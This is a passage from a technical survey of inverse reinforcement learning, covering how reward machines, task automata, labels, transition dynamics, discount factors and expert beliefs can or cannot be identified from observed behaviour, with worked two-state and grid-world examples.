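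A function $h$ scores each word, and a run succeeds if its score reaches a known threshold $\xi$. The expert knows $h$ and looks for the lowest-cost way to succeed, but chooses its actions with Boltzmann noise of strength $\eta$, which plays the same role as $\lambda$ earlier. The observer does not know $h$ but sees a set of runs with their scores, including failed runs.

Wang and Atanasov represent the rule as a weighted finite automaton. This is a list of $m$ numbers $\alpha$ that serves as memory, with one $m\times m$ matrix $W_\sigma$ for each label $\sigma$. The memory starts at $\alpha_0$, each label multiplies it by a matrix, and a final vector $\beta$ turns it into a score:

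$$h(\sigma_0\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_T)=\alpha_0^\top W_{\sigma_0}W_{\sigma_1}\cdots W_{\sigma_T}\,\beta.$$

To find the weights, they arrange the scores in a table known as a Hankel matrix. Each row is the beginning of a word, each column is an ending, and the entry is the score of the two joined together. In the example, a word scores 1 if $g$ comes at some point after $k$, and 0 otherwise:

| Beginning | Ending: nothing | Ending: $g$ | Ending: $kg$ |
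|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $kg$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 3, so the smallest automaton needs to store three numbers. One such automaton uses them to mark three stages: no key, key, and finished. According to a theorem that Wang and Atanasov take from Balle and Mohri (2012), any factorization of the matrix into two factors of rank 3 gives the weights of a smallest automaton. The theorem requires that the chosen beginnings and endings include the empty word and capture the full rank of the rule. If the recorded runs contain too few different words, the matrix has a lower rank and the automaton misses a stage.

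### Planning over pairs and fitting the cost

Once the observer has an automaton, it can plan over pairs $s=(x,\alpha)$ of a state $x$ and the automaton's memory $\alpha$. An action $u$ leads from $(x,\alpha)$ to $(f(x,u),W_\sigma^\top\alpha)$ with $\sigma=\ell(x,u)$, and the task is finished when $\alpha^\top\beta\ge\xi$. For any guess of the cost, finding the lowest-cost way to finish is a shortest-path problem that Dijkstra's algorithm can solve.

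The method then adjusts the guess to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible, using only the successful runs. For each recorded action, it finds the lowest-cost path that begins with that action and the lowest-cost path that begins with each alternative. It lowers the costs along the recorded action's path and raises them along the others, with larger increases for alternatives that the current guess makes too likely. A neural network represents the cost, so each adjustment also affects similar states.

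Wang and Atanasov tested the method on three tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the first, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. In the second, it opens three doors in turn before reaching the goal. In the third, it moves a ball that blocks a door, picks up a key, unlocks the door and picks up a box. For each task they used 32 successful runs and 128 failed runs by an agent acting at random. They did each experiment twice, once with successful runs from a perfect expert ($\eta=0$) and once with successful runs from a noisy one ($\eta=0.5$). The table gives the average return in 64 new layouts, where higher is better and the number after the slash is for the noisy expert.

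| Method | Key and door | Three doors | Ball, key and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Atanasov's method | 0.797 / 0.708 | 0.776 / 0.642 | 0.733 / 0.602 |
| Same method without the automaton | 0.683 / 0.514 | 0.652 / 0.488 | 0.566 / 0.390 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 0.483 / 0.429 | 0.274 / 0.185 | 0.342 / 0.257 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 0.364 / 0.253 | 0.338 / 0.307 | 0.284 / 0.192 |
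| The expert | 0.798 / 0.718 | 0.776 / 0.668 | 0.734 / 0.639 |

With perfect demonstrations, the method matched the expert almost exactly. The best automata stored 5 to 7 numbers in memory for the perfect expert and 9 to 11 for the noisy expert, whose runs contained a wider variety of words.

The version without the automaton still did fairly well, probably because these tasks need less memory than they seem to. The state already includes the object that the agent is carrying, and a locked door forces the agent to get the key first, even without a rule. In the three-room example, where the state is only the room and the door has no lock, the automaton would be necessary.

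The returns measure behaviour under the task's own rule, so they do not show whether the learned cost resembles the true cost, which was 1 for every possible move.

### Which costs fit the behaviour

Suppose that the observer knows the automaton and the expert's exact policy for every pair. Let $V(s)$ be the cheapest remaining cost from the pair $s$, and let $s'$ be the pair that follows after action $u$. The formula for a Boltzmann-rational expert carries over with the signs reversed and no discounting, so every compatible cost has the form

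$$c=A(s,u)+V(s)-V(s'),\qquad V=0\text{ at finished pairs},\qquad c\ge0,$$

where $A(s,u)=\eta\log\frac{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}{\pi(u\mid s)}$ is how much more expensive $u$ is than the expert's favourite action.

Conversely, any $V$ that meets these two conditions gives a compatible cost, as long as the expert's favourite actions lead to the finish from every pair. The costs along any path from $s$ to the finish add up to $V(s)$ plus the sum of $A$ along the path, because the intermediate values of $V$ cancel. Favourite actions have $A=0$, so the lowest-cost path has total cost $V(s)$, and the expert would choose as observed.

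There is therefore one free number for each unfinished pair, just as the value function was free in the problems without a task rule. The condition $c\ge0$ limits these numbers but never fixes them. For instance, adding 1,000 to $V$ at every unfinished pair adds 1,000 to the cost of the last move and changes no other cost. Every successful run makes exactly one last move, so the added cost does not affect any choice.

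As in problems without a task rule, the observer can learn only the ratio $c/\eta$ from a noisy expert, and cannot learn even that from a perfect one. Half of the MiniGrid experiments use a perfect expert.

### Requiring the same cost at every stage

The formula above allows a cost that depends on the stage of the task, so that walking through the door could cost 1 without the key and 1,000 with it. Wang and Atanasov's cost $c(x,u)$ depends only on the state and the action. If the same state $x$ occurs with two different memories $\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$, the two expressions for the cost must agree:

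$$A(s,u)+V(s)-V(s')=A(\bar s,u)+V(\bar s)-V(\bar s'),\qquad s=(x,\alpha),\ \bar s=(x,\bar\alpha).$$

Each such coincidence gives one linear equation in $V$, much as observing an expert in a second environment does, because the stages of a task act like different environments with the same cost.

The three-room example has four unfinished pairs and so four free numbers. The robot can be in the hall with or without the key, and each action there must cost the same in both cases, which gives one equation per action. The equation for going left is $V(\text{hall, no key})=V(\text{hall, key})+2$. The equation for going right then gives $V(\text{goal room, no key})=4$, which leaves two free numbers.

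The observer now knows that bumping into a wall costs 1 and that a round trip from the hall to either the key room or the goal room costs 2, but not how each round trip's cost divides between the outward and return moves. Going right from the hall could cost anything from 0 to 2, with the return move costing the rest. The final fee of 1,000 is no longer possible, because it would also apply when the robot went through the door without the key, and the robot would then do so less often than it does.

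Stage equations can never remove all the ambiguity. Replacing $c(x,u)$ with $c(x,u)+\varphi(x)-\varphi(f(x,u))$ is called potential shaping, where $\varphi$ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task can end. The new cost also does not change from stage to stage, and it fits equally well as long as it is never negative. At best, the equations reduce the free numbers from one per pair $(x,u)$ to one per state where the task cannot end. In the example, those states are the hall and the key room.

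The remaining ambiguity in the costs can matter if the task changes, even if the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the robot no longer needs the key and its new task is to leave the hall and enter either of the other rooms. Its true costs are equal on both sides, so it goes left half the time. However, the costs that fit its earlier behaviour give probabilities of going left that range from 12%, if going left costs 2 and going right costs nothing, to 88%, if those costs are swapped.

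### Automata that differ and rules that differ

The automaton's weights are not unique either. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can replace $\alpha_0^\top$ with $\alpha_0^\top M$, each $W_\sigma$ with $M^{-1}W_\sigma M$, and $\beta$ with $M^{-1}\beta$. Every word keeps its score because each $M$ cancels with an $M^{-1}$. One automaton might record that the robot has the key as $(0,1,0)$ and another as $(5,-2,1)$, so the individual numbers have no meaning on their own. A planner would choose the same actions with either automaton, since their memories correspond one to one and the test for being finished gives the same result.

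It matters much more if two automata give different scores to a word that the demonstrations do not contain. In the third MiniGrid task, the perfect expert always moved the ball away before picking up the key. In one test layout, the lowest-cost solution was to carry the key towards the door before moving the ball. The learned automaton did not count this order as a success, so the agent took a higher-cost route. The demonstrations fit the rules "ball, then key" and "ball and key in either order" equally well. Only a scored run with the order reversed could have distinguished the two rules.

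A task rule and a cost can also explain the same behaviour. Suppose a perfect expert always passes a charging station on its way to the goal, although another route exists. The task may require it to charge, or the other route may have a higher cost. If a run reaches the goal by the other route and scores 0, the rule explains the expert's choice, and if it scores 1, the cost does. Wang and Atanasov's method depends on such scores, which the expert's behaviour does not provide.

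In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) search, without using scores, for the automaton whose memory best predicts the next label in the expert's runs. They then apply maximum-entropy IRL to pairs of automaton state and observation. Their method succeeded on four multi-step tasks in an office grid, such as delivering coffee and mail, where the same IRL method without an automaton failed. On a simulated robot arm, it succeeded on three tasks but not on a fourth that needed a seven-state automaton.

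An automaton learned by predicting labels can include steps the task does not require, though. For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, the learned automaton had six states instead of the necessary four. One of the extra steps appeared because the expert happened to walk through a location labelled D on its way to the coffee, and a D on the route helps predict what comes next.

### Reward machines and what a policy shows about them

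Saqur and colleagues' automaton is a reward machine, which has a finite set of nodes, one of them the starting point. Each label moves the machine from its current node $n$ to another node (or leaves it there) and gives a reward $\delta_r(n,\text{label})$. If the node is treated as part of the state, the reward no longer depends on the past. In most research on learning such machines, the learner sees the rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), for example, an agent learns one from its own experience to solve tasks in which it cannot observe the full state.

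If its size is not limited, a reward machine can encode any reward that depends on the history of labels and takes finitely many values, as long as the task has limited length. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves this by giving the machine a separate node for each step of each possible run, so that it memorizes every run. A bound on the number of nodes is therefore a substantive assumption about the expert.

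Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, worked out what an observer can learn about the expert's machine from its policy without seeing the rewards or the nodes. The expert is entropy-regularized, and the observer knows the dynamics, the labels and how the expert acts in each state after each sequence of labels. Their main tool is the fact that if the expert acts differently in the same state after two different label sequences, the machine must be at different nodes. In the three rooms, the robot usually goes left from the hall at the start but usually goes right once it has been in the key room, so visiting the key room must change the node.

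Each such pair of sequences becomes a constraint. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then searches for the smallest machine that meets all the constraints. Finally, the linear-algebra method from Shehab and co-workers (2024) finds the rewards.

Long histories can in principle reveal something that short ones do not, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of $|S|\,n_{\max}^2$ is enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes allowed. When the true machine and a candidate read the same labels, there are at most $|S|\,n_{\max}^2$ combinations of state, true node and candidate node, so any longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences leaves the final combination unchanged, so if a long pair of histories contradicts the candidate, a shorter pair does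 too.

In practice, label sequences much shorter than the theorem's can be enough. In one example, an expert patrolled four rooms in the order A, B, C, D on a 4 × 4 grid, which gives 16 states and a machine with 4 nodes. The theorem uses sequences of 256 labels, but sequences of 6 left only six possible machines, each the true one with its nodes renamed. Assuming that repeating a label never moves the machine again cut the number of constraints from 168,341 to 7,264.

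Renaming is harmless, but two other kinds of ambiguity can matter. One is that the rewards on the transitions always keep at least one free number per node. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to the office, and let $\gamma=0.9$. Another machine with the same nodes gives 0.9 for picking up the coffee, $-0.1$ for each step spent holding it, and 0 for delivery. Both produce the same behaviour because their rewards differ by potential shaping, with $\Phi=1$ while the expert holds the coffee and $\Phi=0$ otherwise. Such shaping always gives another valid machine, since a node and a label determine the next node. The two machines also produce the same behaviour under any other dynamics with the same labels and discount factor, but someone reading them to find out what the expert cares about would get different answers.

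Nodes at which the expert acts the same way also can't be told apart from its behaviour. In another test, a robot stacked blocks. If it made configuration $a$ and then $b$, it received a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If it passed through a bad configuration $d$, it received 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Either way, its later actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 four-node machines that fitted the policy. They also found a three-node machine, which merges the nodes for success and failure. It can do this by giving all the reward on entry to the merged node, since 1 per step forever is worth the same as a single reward of 10.

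If the environment prevents a label from ever occurring at a certain node, behaviour cannot show how the machine would respond to it there. Shehab and colleagues therefore call two machines policy-equivalent *with respect to a labelled MDP* if they lead to the same policy in that MDP, and they claim to recover the true machine only up to this equivalence. Machines that are equivalent in one building may not be equivalent in another where the rooms connect differently.

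### What a wrong label does

When a label is missing, a learned machine can explain the observed policy exactly and still encode the wrong rule. Suppose that the observer of the three rooms does not know that the key matters and labels only the goal room. The robot starts in the hall, and the key room is the only other unlabelled room, so two unlabelled positions in a row mean that the robot has just been to the key room. A three-node machine can explain the policy exactly by using this pattern in place of the missing label. In a building with an empty room between the hall and the key room, the same pattern would appear as soon as the robot entered the empty room, before it had fetched the key. A robot that followed the machine would turn round there and set off the alarm.

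The observer would have detected the mistake by assuming that repeated labels do not move the machine. Under this assumption, one unlabelled position and three in a row must lead to the same node, but the robot goes left from the hall after one and right after three. No machine of any size can satisfy both conditions, so the observer would know that either the labels or the assumption was wrong.

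Spurious labels cause a different failure. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office without hitting an obstacle. Its faulty sensors report an obstacle at the coffee machine and a second office next to the real one. On a correct run, the true reward machine reads "obstacle" and moves to its failure node, but the agent still receives its reward. Verginis and colleagues point out that no other reward machine over these labels can encode the reward either. For instance, if the agent can wait in place, staying in the false office and moving on to the real one produce the same labels but different rewards.

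Even a fairly accurate sensor can mislead an observer about rare events. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes each sensor by the probability that it detects an event that occurred and the probability that it reports nothing when the event did not occur. If both are 95% and the event occurs on 2% of steps, Bayes' rule gives only a 28% chance that a detection is real. A missed key pickup, unlike a misread position, also affects the observer's view of every later step of the run, because the automaton's state depends on past events.

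*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a learner that weights each run by how certain its labels are and looks for a reward machine that explains the more certain runs. The learner replaces the machine when a new run contradicts it. Across a range of noise levels, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than a recurrent neural network that learned its own memory.

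Parac et al. and Verginis et al. both study agents that receive rewards. Verginis et al. prove that their agent eventually finds an equivalent machine if its beliefs about the labels become more likely right than wrong and its runs are long enough. Such an agent can infer from a reward at an unexpected moment that its machine or its labels are wrong. An observer in IRL has no such signal unless someone scores the runs, as in Wang and Atanasov's method.

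### Inferring the labels as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the assumption that the labels are known. The observer knows the dynamics, how the expert acts in each state after each history of states, and an upper limit on the number of nodes. The solver searches for a labelling function and a machine together. If the expert acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead the machine to different nodes, whatever the labels are. The sufficient length is the same as before, $|S|\,n_{\max}^2$.

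On the patrol task, histories of up to 9 states left 36 solutions. All had the correct machine and the correct division of the 16 cells into four rooms, and they differed only in the names of the nodes and labels. The nodes other than the start can be named in six ways, and so can the labels once the label of one cell is fixed, which gives the 36 solutions. In a warehouse task, where the robot carries goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone, 12 solutions remained, again differing only in names.

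A label learned in this way groups cells that have the same effect on the task, without identifying what they have in common, such as coffee or a cold floor. An observer who knows the labels in advance can reuse a machine in a new building by looking for the coffee there. If the labels were learned, the observer knows which cells matter in the old building but cannot recognize their counterparts in the new one.

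Not knowing the labels also makes the search much larger. The patrol task gave 414 million constraints at length 9, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the observer ask how the expert would act after particular histories. Starting from the solutions that fit short histories, the algorithm looks for pairs of histories for which half of the candidates put the machine at the same node and half put it at different nodes. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the algorithm can rule out the candidates that put the machine at the same node. If the expert acts the same, it can't rule out any, because an expert can act the same way at two different nodes.

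With this method, 292,000 constraints were enough for the patrol task, and the average running time fell from about 7,200 to 3,500 seconds. In the version that compared 200 candidates at a time, 96.6% of 30 trials reached the correct set of solutions by length 13. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average.

These experiments use the expert's exact policy on grids of 16 cells, and Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method. They leave robustness to finite records of behaviour for future work. The algorithm stops early only when all the remaining candidates are renamings of one another. This might never happen in the block-stacking task with the bad configuration, where many different machines fit the policy. Shehab and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, but have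 not yet built this test into the algorithm.

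## When the assumed dynamics are estimated, wrong or not what the expert believes

An observer can be wrong about the transition probabilities $T$ as well as the labels. Taking $T$ as known removes $|S||A|(|S|-1)$ unknowns, but the observer then has to assume that the expert planned with the same $T$. If the expert had different beliefs about the dynamics, the observer mistakes the effects of those beliefs for preferences.

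Take the two-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose that the expert stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.2, and that its reward depends only on the state. Let $q$ be the probability with which the expert believes that a move will succeed; a failed move leaves it where it was. Its log odds of staying in A then give the difference in value between the states, and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues turns this into a difference in reward:

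$$\log4=0.5\,q\,[v(A)-v(B)],\qquad R(A)-R(B)=0.5\,[v(A)-v(B)]+\log4=\Big(1+\frac1q\Big)\log4.$$

If the expert trusts the moves completely, A is worth 2.77 more to it than B, as in the earlier calculation with reliable moves. The difference is 4.16 if it believes the moves work half the time and 15.25 if it believes they work one time in ten, because an expert who doubts that a move will work needs a stronger reason to try it.

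Every value of $q$ gives a reward that reproduces the policy, so the behaviour cannot show which value is right. A record of what followed each action would show how often moves succeed, but not what the expert expected. The choice of $q$ matters once the expert's belief changes. If an expert with $q=0.5$ learns that moves always work, it will stay in A 89% of the time instead of 80%. An observer who had inferred a reward difference of 2.77 would predict no change.

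Besides the expert's beliefs, error can come from the observer estimating $T$ from limited data, or from the expert acting in an environment unlike the one the observer assumes.

### Estimated transition probabilities

The rank test that Rolland and colleagues apply to the matrix $M$ for two experts can give the wrong answer when the transition probabilities are estimated, because almost any random error raises the rank of a rank-deficient matrix. Suppose both experts have the same discount factor and live in identical environments where moves succeed half the time. The second expert then adds no information, and $M$ has rank 2. But if the observer estimates the two success rates as 49% and 51%, the estimated matrix has rank 3, the value that indicates identification.

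Their Theorem 8 replaces the rank with a margin. Suppose that no estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by more than $\epsilon$ in spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector. Let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the estimated $M$. (The theorem as printed has "eigenvalue", but $M$ is not square in general.) The smallest is always zero because of the free constant. The true reward is identifiable up to a constant if

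$$\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

Errors of size $\epsilon$ can shift a singular value by at most the right-hand side, so a $\sigma$ above it cannot come from estimation error alone.

In the two-state example, which has two actions, the condition is $\sigma>\epsilon$ when the larger of the two discount factors is 0.5. If the observer estimates that moves always work and the second expert has $\gamma=0$, then $\sigma=0.48$. An error of one percentage point in the success rate of moves makes $\epsilon=0.02$, so the conclusion holds for errors of up to 24 points. If the second expert has $\gamma=0.49$, then $\sigma=0.009$ and the largest error the conclusion can tolerate is less than half a point. The pair of identical environments fails the test, as it should, since $\sigma$ is 0.006 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02.

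Theorem 9 gives the number of samples $N$ that such accuracy takes. With probability above $1-\delta$, every action's estimated matrix satisfies

$$\|T_a-\hat T_a\|_2\ \le\ |S|\sqrt{\frac{\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{2(|S|+1)\log(|S||A|/\delta)}{3N}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many samples. At $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 70 samples when the second expert has $\gamma=0$ and about 111,000 when it has $\gamma=0.49$.

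Even when the test shows that a unique reward exists, the observer computes it from imperfect numbers. For the single expert above, an observer who assumed a success rate of 90% instead of 100% would infer a difference of 2.93 instead of 2.77.

### An expert who acted under different dynamics

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose dynamics differ from the expert's, such as a self-driving system that learns from a driver in a different car. The expert acts under $T^E$. The learner knows only its own dynamics $T^L$ and receives the expert's occupancy, the discounted share of time the expert spends in each state. It looks for the most random policy that has the same occupancy under $T^L$, which also yields a reward. Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, because the right actions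 for reaching a goal differ from one car to another.

Matching states instead of actions removes part of the error in the two-state example. Suppose moves fail half the time for the expert and never for the learner. The expert knows its own environment, values A 4.16 more than B, starts in A and behaves as before. If the learner copied the expert's action probabilities, it would infer a difference of 2.77. If it instead matches the 93.3% of discounted time that the expert spends in A, it goes to A 87% of the time from either state and infers a difference of 3.74. Its return under the true reward is then about 1% lower than if it had inferred that reward correctly.

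The loss can be much larger in general. Let $d$ be the largest difference between $T^L$ and $T^E$ for any state and action, adding up the absolute differences over next states. Viano and colleagues compare the learner's policy with the one it would have learned if the expert had demonstrated under $T^L$. For an optimal expert, the two policies' total rewards under $T^L$ differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d,$$

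where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. They show that this bound is tight. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of $d$ is 90. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in total, so the guarantee is empty once $d$ exceeds 0.22, which happens when the success rate of a single action is wrong by 11 percentage points. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator must be before a learner matches an expert inside it. To keep the loss below 1 in this example, every success rate must be right to within about half a point.

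Sometimes the learner cannot match the expert. If the expert never leaves A and the learner's attempts to stay there fail 10% of the time, no policy gives the learner the same occupancy. Viano and colleagues test whether a match is possible by comparing the ranks of two matrices, which shows whether the matching equations have a solution. However, the test does not require the solution to consist of valid probabilities. If the learner's moves out of A also fail 10% of the time, the equations have a solution in which the learner chooses "stay" with probability 1.125, so the test wrongly reports that a match exists.

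Their remedy is to train the learner against an adversary. For example, with $\alpha=0.9$, the learner's own dynamics determine 90% of each transition and the adversary chooses the other 10%, which covers every environment with $d\le0.2$. The learner looks for a policy that matches the expert's occupancy even in the worst of these environments. In experiments on finite and continuous problems, this version performed more stably than the standard method when the dynamics differed.

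### A slightly wrong discount factor or transition law

Viano and colleagues' bound shrinks to zero as the mismatch disappears. Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion because they ask whether the inferred reward is close to the true one, whereas Viano and colleagues ask whether the learner performs well in the environment for which it inferred the reward.

They measure closeness with a STARC metric, which ignores differences in scale, potential shaping and next-state redistribution because these cannot affect how a reward ranks policies. The distance is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for two rewards that rank them in opposite orders. It is small exactly when the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other is small.

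Their Theorem 73 concerns an observer who assumes transition probabilities $T_1$ when the expert used different ones, $T_2$. If the observer's model of behaviour ignores next-state redistribution, as the perfect, entropy-regularized and Boltzmann-rational models all do, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within any distance below 0.5 of the true one, however close $T_1$ and $T_2$ are. Theorem 74 gives the same result for two different discount factors, provided that the model ignores potential shaping and that the choice of action affects the next state somewhere. Theorems 62 and 63, the exact versions, show that under the same conditions an observer with the wrong $T$ or $\gamma$ is not even guaranteed to infer a reward with the right optimal policies.

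Why should a tiny error do so much damage? Take the two-state example with an expert whose discount factor is 0.9 and an observer who assumes 0.89. The observer cannot detect potential shaping under 0.89. Choose $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=-1{,}000$, which adds the following to any reward:

| Transition | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 |
| Move from A to B | −890 |
| Stay in B | 110 |
| Move from B to A | 1,000 |

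At the observer's discount factor of 0.89, moving to B and staying there adds $-890+0.89\times110/0.11=0$, the same as staying in A. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would instead gain $-890+0.9\times110/0.1=100$ by going to B. If its true reward is 1 for every step in A and 0 in B, the observer may return a reward under which going to B is far better for this agent. In general, shaping under one discount factor equals shaping under another plus a reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$ for arriving in $s'$, which can be made arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough $\Phi$. The same thing happens with transition probabilities in the earlier bakery example, where the opening rate rose from 80% to 90%.

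The value of 0.5 arises because two true rewards can lead to the same behaviour under the expert's parameters and still be at distance 1 from each other under the parameters used to compare them. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from one of the two.

These are worst-case results, and the example needs rewards in the hundreds for an error of 0.01 to produce a mistake. If the observer knew that $\Phi$ could not exceed 10, the spurious reward would be at most 0.1 per step. The mistake also depends on the free numbers in the compatible set, so an assumption that removes them can make it smaller. With a state-only reward and reliable moves, the inferred difference between A and B is $\log4/\gamma$, so an observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.49$ instead of 0.5 gets 2.83 instead of 2.77. The theorems do not apply to this observer, because a shaped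 version of a state-only reward is usually no longer state-only. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the set of rewards as a way to weaken their results.

They also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who simulated several models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors fell as the models improved.

Skalse and Abate point out that reinforcement learning researchers choose the discount factor $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often difficult to establish afterwards which value produced a policy. People's choices may not fit any single $\gamma$. For example, someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, which no constant discount factor can explain. Many behavioural studies find that people discount in this "hyperbolic" way, and Evans and colleagues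 (2016) adapted IRL to such agents.

Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Abbring and Daljord that the discount factor is identifiable under certain restrictions on the reward if people's beliefs are correct. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who showed that one can identify both the reward and the discount factor by observing experts with different planning horizons.

### Learning what the expert believes

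Instead of assuming the expert's beliefs, an observer can try to infer them together with the reward. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set the problem up with three unknowns: the reward, the dynamics $T_A$ that the agent believes in, and the real dynamics $T$. The probability of a recorded run is

$$P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

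where the policy $\pi$ depends on the reward and on $T_A$, but not on $T$. Their method adjusts all the unknowns by gradient ascent until the recorded runs are as likely as possible.

If $T_A$ and $T$ can differ, this formula splits into two problems. The observed transitions determine $T$ but give no information about $T_A$, so the choices have to determine both $T_A$ and the reward. The two-state example shows that this is impossible in general. In their experiment, Herman and colleagues therefore assume that the expert knows the true dynamics. The expert's choices then help estimate $T$, even for actions the expert never took. For example, if a walker goes the long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross.

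They tested this on a grid made from a satellite image. A move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground, with a 10% chance of veering to either side, but only 30% of the time in the forest. The reward had two features, the brightness of the image and whether the agent was at its goal. The method estimated 45 numbers for the dynamics as well as the two reward weights. It predicted the expert's choices better than two methods that first estimated the dynamics by counting transitions, needed far fewer demonstrations, and recovered more accurate transition probabilities. It also did better when they transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second image. This is good evidence that an expert's choices can make up for sparse transition data, but the experiment didn't test experts with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

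*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with mistaken beliefs directly, but makes the stronger assumption that the rewards of some tasks are known. The method uses a person's actions in these tasks to find the believed dynamics that best explain them. It then holds those dynamics fixed and infers the reward in a new task.

The two-state example shows why this helps. Suppose that the observer gives the expert a reward of 3 for every step it spends in A and knows that the expert values nothing else. If the expert believes that its moves always work, it will try to go to A 82% of the time. If it believes that they work half the time, it will try 73% of the time. An observer who sees 73% concludes that $q=0.5$, and can then infer from the expert's behaviour in the original task that the rewards of the two states differ by 4.16.

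One task with a known reward is often not enough to identify a person's beliefs about the dynamics if those beliefs can take any form. A person who walks towards a target might believe that every action leads straight to it, and this belief would explain their behaviour in that task. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, because no such belief can explain the behaviour in all of them. They also tried assuming that the person's expectations always match the real effect of some available action, as when a pilot confuses the left thruster with the right. This made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were close to reality.

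In a simulated grid, standard IRL with the true dynamics failed to learn the reward of a user with false beliefs about the dynamics, but IRL with the inferred beliefs recovered it accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which learned the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the approach that inferred the beliefs from known tasks.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as nine tasks with known rewards. The method fitted up to seven parameters of the game's physics to the players' actions, and the best-fitting game ran more slowly than the real one. Players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. Reddy and colleagues then gave them an assistant that inferred what each player expected an action to do and chose the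 action that would actually have that effect.

| Measure | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1–7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1–7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" (1–7) | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The players also landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Reddy and colleagues take these results as support for the inferred beliefs. However, the assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft might help anyone, including a player who understands the physics but reacts too slowly. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard. The study with people tested assistance, while the inference of an unknown reward was tested only in simulation.

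The method also assumes that beliefs stay constant. A player who is still learning the controls acts on different beliefs in the tenth game than in the first. Rawat and Rust similarly point out that a model of someone who is learning how rewarding their options are has to include that person's current beliefs in the state.

### When the expert's rationality is unknown too

In the two-state example, an expert who trusts the moves completely but chooses more noisily, with $\lambda=1.5$ instead of 1, would also go to A 73% of the time when the observer pays it 3. Larger payments would not distinguish the two experts, because both would respond to any payment in the same way. To tell them apart, the observer has to know something about how the expert turns its values into choices.

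*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent by a reward and a planner, which can be any rule for turning a reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. The expert who stays in A 80% of the time and in B 20% could be a softmax planner who prefers A, could have the opposite preference and get every decision backwards, or could have no preference and follow these probabilities out of habit. All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly. Watching the expert in more environments does not help, because the observer can always suppose a planner that produces whatever the expert does in each of them.

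Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a few lines to that program gives an explanation in which the expert wants nothing and just follows the policy. This explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one, whatever the expert really wants. Skalse and Abate summarize the result as showing that an algorithm favouring explanations whose planner and reward are jointly simple always admits degenerate solutions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, for example about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

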